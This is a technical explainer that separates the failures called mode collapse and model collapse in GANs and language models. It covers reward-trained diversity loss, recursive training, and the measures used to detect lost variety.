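# The different failures called mode collapse and model collapse

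## Modes, distributions and the origin of the two names

Mode collapse and model collapse are names for failures of generative models, the machine-learning systems that produce text, images or other data resembling the examples they learned from. The names differ by one letter, and researchers use them for at least four different faults. Each fault makes a model's output poorer or less varied than it should be, but they arise at different points and under different kinds of training.

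Suppose that someone asks a model for a short story a thousand times, in a thousand separate conversations.

- *Mode dropping* affects generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network, the generator, makes examples while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN that learned from a library full of ghost stories, romances and westerns returns a thousand stories without a single ghost.
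- *Post-training diversity loss* affects language models after the further training that turns them into assistants. Before that training the model wrote about whalers, divorces and robots; now it writes about a lighthouse keeper nearly every time, though each story may be good on its own.
- A *repetition loop* lies inside one text. Story 412 reaches its third paragraph and then repeats the same sentence until it hits the length limit, while the other 999 may be perfectly normal.
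- *Recursive degradation* takes several models. A second model learns from the first one's thousand stories and a third from the second's; the unusual stories vanish first, and some generations later the prose itself goes wrong.

### A model as a distribution

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) defines a generative model as one that learns an estimate of an unknown probability distribution from examples drawn from it. Some models can compute the probability of a given example, while others, including GANs, mainly produce samples. In both cases, each of the thousand stories is one draw from the model's distribution. Variety is a property of that distribution, so it can't be judged from a single story.

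In elementary statistics, the mode is the most frequent value. Researchers working on generative models use the word more loosely, for any region of the data or of the possible answers where probability concentrates, such as one kind of image or reply. Ghost stories, for example, are a mode of the library. The boundaries between modes are partly a matter of judgement. Victorian and modern ghost stories could count as one mode or two, so a claim that a model has lost modes depends on how finely someone has divided them.

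A language model builds its distribution over whole texts out of small steps. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones so far. The probability of a text $x$ of $T$ tokens is then the product of these steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model writes a story by drawing one token, appending it to the text and repeating, so a small early preference can affect much of what follows. If the first sentence nearly always introduces a lighthouse, the stories will resemble one another even if the later words vary widely.

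Temperature is a setting of this drawing process, and changing it does not change the trained model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) explains that temperature rescales the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescaling so that the total is 1. For example, if two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, these become about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. The order of preference never changes. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) describes the usual trade-off, in which low temperatures give better but more uniform samples and high temperatures give more varied but worse ones. A thousand similar stories may therefore result only from a low temperature.

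Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$$

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the entropy is about 0.06, and a certain answer has an entropy of zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that people easily confuse: the entropy of the next token, of the whole response, and of the answer extracted from it. A model that varied its adjectives but always told the same plot would have high token entropy and plot entropy close to zero. The paper also notes that none of the three measures correctness. Low entropy is desirable for a question like "what is 7 times 8?"

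### From pretraining to reward training

A language model acquires its distribution in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives in one of the many ways its training data make plausible. All later training is called post-training, and it commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers.

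Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model, which researchers call a policy at this stage, learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the SFT model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives a simple example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

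Reward training changes what counts as success. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) contrasts a generative model, which should capture a diverse distribution, with a policy, which should pick the best action. If one story earns a higher reward than all others, a policy with no KL penalty does best by writing that story every time, although this would be a failure by the standard of pretraining.

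### The two directions of KL divergence

The penalty in RLHF is a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the distribution written first supplies the weights. Much of the theory of lost variety depends on this asymmetry, which an example with two answers is enough to show.

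Let the target give answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and let the model give A 0.99 and B 0.01. With the model first,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target}) = 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The neglected answer B hardly enters the sum, because the model almost never produces it and its weight is only 0.01. With the target first,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model}) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

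Now B carries half the weight, and the ratio of 50 between its target probability and its model probability dominates the result. The gap widens as B disappears:

| Model's probability of B | Entropy of the model | KL(model‖target) | KL(target‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

With the model first, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, even if the model drops an answer altogether. No probability can exceed 1, so the model can make no answer more than twice as likely as the target does. With the target first, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of B approaches zero.

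Different stages of training minimise KL divergence in different directions. Goodfellow showed that maximum likelihood, the standard method in pretraining, amounts to minimising KL(data‖model), which penalises omissions. SFT has the same form, with the chosen answers as the data. Korbak and colleagues proved that reward training with a KL penalty instead minimises KL(model‖target), where the target is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high-reward answers.

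The table does not show that the second direction causes collapse. Both divergences reach zero at the same place, 0.5 and 0.5, so a model that can represent the target and trains to the end keeps both answers whichever direction it minimises. The direction matters when the model cannot represent the target or stops training early. Goodfellow's illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Minimising KL(data‖model) spreads the curve across both humps and the empty space between them, while minimising KL(model‖data) places it on one hump. He argued that this choice does not explain mode collapse in GANs, because GANs built to minimise KL(data‖model) still produced few modes, and because KL(model‖data) favours as many modes as the model can represent.

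Papers use the labels "forward" and "reverse" for KL divergence inconsistently. Korbak and colleagues call the divergence reverse when the model comes first, whereas *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(policy‖reference) forward. Writing out the order of the arguments avoids the confusion.

### How the names spread

The older name, "mode collapse", comes from GAN research. When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, they warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output, even though different inputs should give different images. By the time of his tutorial, Goodfellow used "mode collapse" as the main name and gave Helvetica as an alternative. He added that complete collapse is rare and partial collapse common, as when a generator makes many images with the same colours or several views of the same dog.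 Later GAN papers put more weight on the missing data. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes a limited range of samples from the real distribution, and *Language GANs Falling Short*, on text-generating GANs, describes a generator that produces only a subset of the modes in its training data.

Researchers described the problem in reward-trained language models before it was called mode collapse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) justified its KL penalty partly as a way to deter the policy "from collapsing to a single mode". In May 2022, Korbak and colleagues called the effect of unpenalised reward training "distribution collapse". The lasting name came that November from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about an OpenAI model that repeatedly gave nearly the same reply. The post's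 author took the term from "a common problem that plagues GANs" and at first blamed RLHF, but later withdrew that attribution.

The term's meaning changed when it moved to language models. A reply to that post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, gave it a measurable definition, a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. That definition doesn't mention kinds of example in the training data. GAN researchers had compared a model's output with the data, whereas language model researchers in practice compared it with the output of the same model before post-training. By 2024 the new sense was established enough to appear in the title of *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, which looks for it in the stories that models write.

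"Entropy collapse" is a related term. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses it for a reinforcement learning run in which a model learned to write database queries. The run had no KL penalty, and the model's policy entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. The concern was more about learning than about dull output, because a policy that has stopped trying alternatives can discover little more. Accuracy levelled off sooner than in a run that kept a small penalty early on.

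"Model collapse" has a separate origin. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *The Curse of Recursion* for what happens when models learn from the output of earlier models. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Model Dementia* and used that name for the effect. In the journal version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) defined model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models, in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, or rare cases. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead described models that degrade until the latest one is useless. A model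 that has lost its rare cases but still works has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second. One later count found eight definitions in use.

### Where reference works disagree

Reference sources define mode collapse differently. IBM's explainer *What is model collapse?* (Gomstyn and Jonker, 2024) calls it "a phenomenon specific to GAN models". The web reference page *Generative AI mode collapse* defines it as the loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction training, and calls this analogous to a broader mode collapse in generative models. IBM's restriction to GANs fits the history of the term, but it was already out of date as a description of usage in October 2024.

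Online encyclopedia entries are inconsistent about how the two terms relate. An entry on mode collapse lists model collapse as one mechanism that produces it. The companion entry on model collapse treats the narrowing after reward training as related to the collapse caused by recursive training but mechanistically distinct, because it needs no machine-made text in the training data. These positions can be reconciled if "mode collapse" means any shortage of variety, but the term then no longer identifies a cause. Even this broad definition does not fully cover model collapse, because Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of their language models also began to produce text that the original model would never have produced.

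The two failures are also easy to confuse because their symptoms overlap. Gomstyn and Jonker list repetitive text among the signs of model collapse in language models, but one story stuck in a loop is not, on its own, evidence that the model was trained on machine-generated text.

Three other uses of "collapse" are different things again:

- Neural collapse, as Xie and Hu describe it, is a regular and often beneficial pattern late in the training of classifiers, in which the internal features of each class converge on that class's average.
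- Representation collapse occurs when a model maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same internal vector.
- Posterior collapse occurs in variational autoencoders, which compress each example into a code and rebuild it, when the rebuilding half learns to ignore the code.

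## How loss of variety is measured, and against what

A claim that a model has too little variety is incomplete without the level at which variety is missing and a reference for how much there should be.

Variety can be missing within one text, across several samples for the same prompt, across prompts, or across successive models. A model can have variety at one of these levels and lack it at another. For example, a model that writes a different story for each prompt, but repeats that story whenever it gets the same prompt, has plenty of variety across prompts and none across samples. Someone who collected only one story for each of a thousand prompts would not detect the repetition.

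Loss of variety can be measured against the training data, the base model, a human population or the set of correct answers. Suppose two answers to the same question match 15% of the time when they come from a base model, 30% when they come from its post-trained version, and 30% when they come from two people. The post-trained model has lost variety relative to the base model, but if people are the reference, it has the right amount and the base model had too much.

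*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses correctness as a reference to separate useful variety from error. It measures variety across all of a model's answers and across only the correct ones. The share of the loss that remained when only correct answers were counted ranged from under 10% on one programming benchmark to 83% on a test of instruction following.

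| Failure | Level | Usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mode dropping | Across samples from one generator | Training data |
| Post-training diversity loss | Across samples for one prompt, sometimes across prompts | Base model, human population or correct answers |
| Repetition loop | Within one text | Human-written text, as in the training data |
| Recursive degradation | Across successive models | The original human data |

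### Why scores for single answers cannot reveal narrowing

Most evaluations give each answer a score and report the average. If $q(y)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ and $s(y)$ is the score, the average is

$$\sum_y q(y)\, s(y)$$

An average score doesn't measure variety, because each answer is graded without comparing it to the others. If every good story earns 8 points, a model that writes a thousand different good stories averages 8, and so does a model that writes one good story a thousand times. If the repeated story earns 8.1 instead, the model that repeats it scores higher, no matter how many stories are graded.

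Human judges can also miss a loss of variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) considers a hypothetical judge who must decide whether a sentence came from a person or a model, where people use every sentence in some set equally often. A judge who doesn't know the model's probabilities does no better than chance, whether the model is perfect or only ever returns one sentence from the set. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) likewise notes that showing raters a few samples tests quality but not coverage.

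Hashimoto and colleagues gave a classifier both the model's probability for each sentence and crowdworkers' rating of how typical the sentence is. A sentence that people find typical but that has a low model probability points to an omission. They tested this on a model that wrote news headlines, scoring quality and diversity on scales where 1 means no detectable defect. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.92 but cut the diversity score from 0.95 to 0.34, a loss that human ratings alone would not have shown.

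Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a similar case in a working recommendation system. Its accuracy measures showed no problem while its recommendations became highly repetitive. Confirming the repetition took one to two weeks and a deliberate check of output entropy. This is one engineer's account of one system, but it fits the arithmetic.

Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to human text, not from text the model generates. It penalises omissions. Tevet and Berant (2020) note in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that a chatbot that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets infinite perplexity if the test data contain any other reply. But a model that picks words uniformly at random also scores very badly, despite its great variety. Perplexity is also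 measured before temperature and other sampling settings are applied, so it doesn't reflect any variety they remove.

### What the common measures count

*Token entropy*, the spread of the next-token probabilities, can be high when only the wording varies, as with the stories that share one plot. It can also look low when the range of texts is huge. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens, so 500 tokens averaging 0.1 nats each give 50 nats, the same entropy as $e^{50}$ equally likely texts. A 2023 dispute over an OpenAI model was partly about whether token entropy is the right evidence of collapse.

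*Distinct n-grams* is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) divided by the total number. This ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists had met the problem decades earlier, when they measured children's vocabulary and found that a child's score fell the more the child spoke. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different tokens $N$ by the number expected from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

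$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, EAD's denominator is 990 for 1,000 tokens and about 43,200 for 100,000 tokens, so the correction makes little difference for a few short replies. Across ten dialogue systems, EAD raised the rank correlation with human judgements of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

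Neither version measures meaning. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to answer questions with sets of replies that varied either in content or only in wording. One worker answered "what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more replies to the same effect. Human raters could distinguish such sets from sets with varied content, but distinct n-grams could not. The n-gram measures did follow temperature closely, so Tevet and Berant concluded that sampling settings mostly change the form of a text. A rise in distinct n-grams at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence that the content of a model's output is more varied. Variety in wording and variety in meaning can also move in opposite directions. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative-writing test, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training while a measure of semantic distance fell from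 0.54 to 0.20.

That semantic measure is *mean embedding distance*, often called SBERT after the Sentence-BERT family of models. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. One weakness is that the score rises more slowly as the number of different answers grows. With $k$ equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of answer, the expected distance between two random answers is $1 - 1/k$, so going from two kinds to four raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

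*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which one property was changed at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how different the categories were. Each measure had to put five datasets in the right order. No measure responded to one property alone. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the true order fell by roughly half on Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best overall. The results also depended on the embedding model, and with a different model mean distance did reasonably well on two of the three properties. The benchmark used single sentences, so its ranking may not carry over to whole stories.

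The *Vendi score* addresses the flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the similarities between $n$ answers into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ and compute

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and show how the answers divide among independent directions of difference. The result is an effective number of dissimilar answers. Identical answers score 1, completely dissimilar ones score $n$, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Ninety copies of one story and ten of an unrelated one score 1.4.

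The Vendi Score needs no reference data, so it is easy to apply, but it has no target value to compare a result against. It also ignores quality, so a set of unrelated gibberish scores well. It can detect a loss of variety that counting categories would miss. Friedman and Dieng used it to show that GANs that produced every labelled kind of image could still be less diverse than their training data.

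*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at $k = 16$ the first model reaches almost 1 and the second stays at 0.5. If the gap between two models widens as $k$ grows, the lower-scoring model no longer samples approaches that sometimes worked. But a model that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k, so pass@k does not measure variety among correct solutions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds diff@k, which counts different final answers. Reinforcement learning lowered this count even on problems the model had not yet solved, so the drop cannot be explained only by the model settling on correct answers.

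### Collision probability and the collision ratio

Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution $p$ it is

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The inverse of the collision probability, $1/C(p)$, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines the collision ratio, $R = C(q)/C(p)$, as the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers have too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means they have too much.

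If a population answers a question in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which gives 1/0.30 = 3.3 effective answers. A model that gives the same four answers with probabilities 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 has a collision probability of 0.73, which gives 1.4 effective answers. The population has about 2.4 times as many effective answers as the model.

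Squaring gives rare answers very little weight. If the model drops the fourth answer and moves its 0.1 to the third, the ratio is only 1.13, although a tenth of the population has disappeared. The exponential of the entropy, another effective number, gives rare answers more weight. For the original example, it is 3.6 against 1.7. Both measures are Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices from ecology that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends to account for similarity.

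A ratio of 1 also doesn't prove that a model matches its target. If the target gives four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model reverses them to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the collision probability is 0.30 for both, even though the target's most likely answer is the model's least likely.

Two stories or programs are almost never identical word for word, so for these Skobelev and colleagues replace exact matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged over pairs. This is mean pairwise similarity, so Su and colleagues' doubts about that measure may apply here too.

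### When fine-tuning narrows a model and when it does not

Skobelev and colleagues wanted to know whether narrow output is inherent in language models or only a sign that a model has not yet learned its target. Their analysis starts from the fact that training the same model repeatedly, on fresh samples from the same target, gives slightly different results. Let $b$ be the bias, the average trained distribution minus the target $p$. Then the expected ratio is

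$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\Big]$$

The variance term and the squared bias can only raise the ratio. The variance term measures how much the runs differ from one another. If the target is 50/50 and half the runs end at 70/30 and half at 30/70, their average matches the target, but each run has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50.

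The last term is positive when the model's errors favour answers that are already common, and negative when they favour rare ones. In the example above, the squared bias adds 0.28 and the last term adds 0.16, which raises the collision probability from 0.30 to 0.73. A model that gave all four answers equal probability would have a squared bias of 0.05 and a last term of −0.10, for a collision probability of 0.25. Imperfect training can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied.

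The paper also proves a limit on the size of the gap:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof treats collision probability as an average over pairs of answers. The averages for two distributions cannot differ by more than their distributions of pairs do, and a standard inequality bounds that difference by the KL divergence. The divergence has the target as its first argument, which is the direction that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises, so a model that SFT brings close enough to its target must also have nearly the right collision probability. The bound can be loose, and in the example it allows a gap of 0.76 when the actual gap is 0.43. It is also of little use for long texts because per-token divergences add up. With an average divergence of only 0.01 per token, the bound rules nothing out after 100 tokens.

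In the first of three experiments, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes, on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models started from random weights and were too varied with the least data and too narrow at most larger sizes. In the other, the models started out concentrated on 32 common tokens. With only 500 training sequences, they collided about 4.5 times as often as the target, mainly because the runs disagreed with one another. The two set-ups differed in model size and language as well as starting point, so the results show that models can have too much or too little variety, but not which difference was responsible.

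The second experiment used three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The researchers gave four small instruction-tuned models a demographic persona and a question, then compared the models' answer probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real respondents from that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B's was close to 1. Fine-tuning on a little survey data raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to as much as 2.22. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

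In the third experiment, each model wrote 32 Python programs for each of about 2,600 contest problems. The researchers compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. Some of the starting ratios here were above 1 and others were below.

| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
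| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B's answers varied too little on survey questions and too much on programming tasks, so a single verdict on its variety would have been wrong for one of them.

The survey result is stronger than the code result. It held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training, with median ratios of 1.01 to 1.05. The answer distributions also moved closer to the human ones, which rules out the reversed-probabilities problem as the main explanation. The code comparison covers only programs that Python can parse, which made up 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output before fine-tuning and 89.7% after. The two Qwen models also ran with different default settings, so only one reasoned before answering. This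 makes the table unreliable for comparing models.

### What the result leaves open about reward training

The paper's title says that fine-tuning fixes mode collapse, and the experiments support this when the training examples come from the population the model should match. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution its examples came from. If those examples lack variety, training on more of them will reduce the variety of the model's outputs.

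Skobelev and colleagues ran no reward training. They do extend their accounting to it, by splitting the gap between a reward-trained model $\hat\pi$ and the human target $p$ into two parts, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that would be optimal for the reward and the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(p) = \big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(\pi^*)\big) + \big(C(\pi^*) - C(p)\big)$$

If the model is capable enough and training succeeds, more data can bring the trained model closer to $\pi^*$, but not necessarily $\pi^*$ closer to the human target, because the best policy under a reward need not match the spread of human answers. The paper does not establish whether $\pi^*$ is narrower than the human target, which depends on the reward, the reference policy and the population chosen for comparison.

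## Missing modes in generative adversarial networks

A GAN's generator never sees the training data. It turns a random input $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and all its information about real images comes through the discriminator, which gives each image $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of being real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained both networks on one objective:

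$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise this quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

With that discriminator, the objective equals $-\ln 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence is the average of two KL divergences, one from the data distribution and one from the generator's, each to an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, so in theory a GAN that reaches the optimum omits no part of the data distribution.

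### How the outputs bunch together

The theory assumes that the discriminator is always optimal for the current generator. In practice, each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, and the generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the image with the highest score.

Suppose the training data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator currently makes 60% cats.

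1. The best discriminator gives cats a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), about 0.45, and dogs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), about 0.56.
2. Against those fixed scores, the generator does best by making only dogs. If one dog scores slightly higher than the rest, it does best by making only that dog.
3. The discriminator catches up. Dogs now score 0.5/(0.5 + 1), about 0.33, while cats, which the generator no longer makes, score 1.
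4. The generator now does best by making only cats, and the cycle repeats.

Real generators take small steps, so they don't jump from one animal to the other. But *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point. Whether the collapse goes further depends on how quickly the discriminator responds, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

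Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explain in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that the discriminator doesn't push the outputs apart again because it judges each image separately. Similar images therefore receive similar gradients, and no signal pushes them apart. After a collapse, the discriminator learns to reject the repeated image, but identical outputs receive identical corrections and move together.

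Goodfellow described mode collapse as a problem of the order in which the two networks are optimized. If the discriminator responds to the generator (min over $G$ of max over $D$), the generator's optimal output distribution is the data distribution. In the reverse order, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator and maps every input to one point. Gradient descent on both networks does not clearly favour either order.

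### Three faults under one name

"Mode collapse" in GANs can mean that whole modes are absent, that variation within a mode is too small, or that the generator moves from mode to mode during training.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates missing modes with a model that is trained on animal pictures, including lizards, but never produces a lizard. It distinguishes this from the Helvetica scenario, in which different inputs give the same output. Either can happen without the other. For example, a generator may map many inputs to each picture and still produce every kind of animal.

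Metz and colleagues tested variation within a mode by giving handwritten digits random colours. A generator could produce all ten digits but in too narrow a range of colours, and the missing colours were almost impossible to notice by eye. With the largest networks, their method lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated colours from 0.034 to 0.025.

Cycling showed up most clearly in an experiment where the data were points in eight small clusters (Gaussians) arranged in a circle. A standard GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without settling. With the paper's method, called unrolling, the generator spread over all eight. Someone who examined only one saved copy of the standard GAN would have reported seven missing modes, although the generator produced points in other clusters at other times.

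The number of missing modes also depends heavily on the set-up. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017) reports that a standard GAN covered one of eight clusters on a similar ring, whereas Lin and colleagues, using different networks, found an average of 6.3. Mode counts also need to be read alongside a measure of sample quality. The GAN that covered one cluster placed 99.3% of its points close to a cluster centre. On a grid of 25 clusters, an unrolled GAN covered 23.6, but only 16% of its points were close to any centre.

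### What the remedies change

Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch. For each image, it adds a measure of how closely that image's internal features match those of the others. The discriminator can then recognize a batch of near-copies as generated even if each copy is realistic, and the gradient can push the copies apart.

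Packing is a simpler version of the same idea. The discriminator receives $m$ images at once, all real or all generated, and gives the whole set one score. If the data are half cats and half dogs and the generator makes only dogs, the best discriminator gives a single dog a score of 0.33. Only 1/16 of real sets of four are all dogs, so the best packed discriminator gives such a set a score of about 0.06. Lin and colleagues only had to enlarge the discriminator's input layer.

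Unrolling changes the generator's update by simulating several future discriminator updates and calculating the generator's gradient through them. Moving towards one point then reduces the generator's loss by less, because the simulated discriminator has already begun to reject that point. The computation needed for each training step grows linearly with the number of simulated updates.

Wasserstein GANs replace the discriminator with a critic, a network that gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability, and limit how steeply the score can change between similar images. The critic estimates the earth-mover distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. An ordinary discriminator that separates real from generated images perfectly has an almost flat output, so it gives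 the generator little to learn from. The critic's score keeps a useful slope, so researchers can train the critic to its optimum before each generator update. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) argued that training the critic this way makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator.

All of these methods change the discriminator, or the signal the generator receives from it, during training. Ordinary language model pretraining has no discriminator, so these methods do not apply to it.

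### Counting modes in stacked digits

Researchers built a dataset with 1,000 known modes to test such methods on images. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 combinations. After the generator is trained, a separate classifier identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated images, and a combination counts as covered if it appears at least once. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times, so missing combinations are unlikely to be due to chance.

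Srivastava and colleagues used this test for VEEGAN, a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to random inputs. The error in recovering the original input gives the generator a training signal even where the discriminator's output is flat. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with packing, along with the test that Metz and colleagues had run with deliberately small discriminators. ALI, in the table below, is an earlier GAN that also maps images back to inputs.

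| Method | Modes covered, VEEGAN test | Discriminator ¼ of generator's size | Discriminator ½ of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN, original reports | 99 | 31 | 628 |
| Standard GAN, rerun by Lin and colleagues | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| ALI | 16 | – | – |
| VEEGAN | 150 | – | – |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Unrolling (10 steps in the last two columns) | 49 | 327 | 817 |
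| Packing, 2 images | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, 4 images | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

The table is good evidence that these methods can recover modes, but weak evidence for any general ranking. Packing did best in the first two columns, but the last column shows no clear winner. Minibatch discrimination covered fewer modes than a standard GAN in one test and more in another. The results also depend on network size. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 modes without any remedy, so they used small ones. On plain handwritten digits, *Comparison of Generative Adversarial Networks Architectures Which Reduce Mode Collapse* (Hong, 2019) later found packing only slightly better than a standard GAN, and VEEGAN worse than both.

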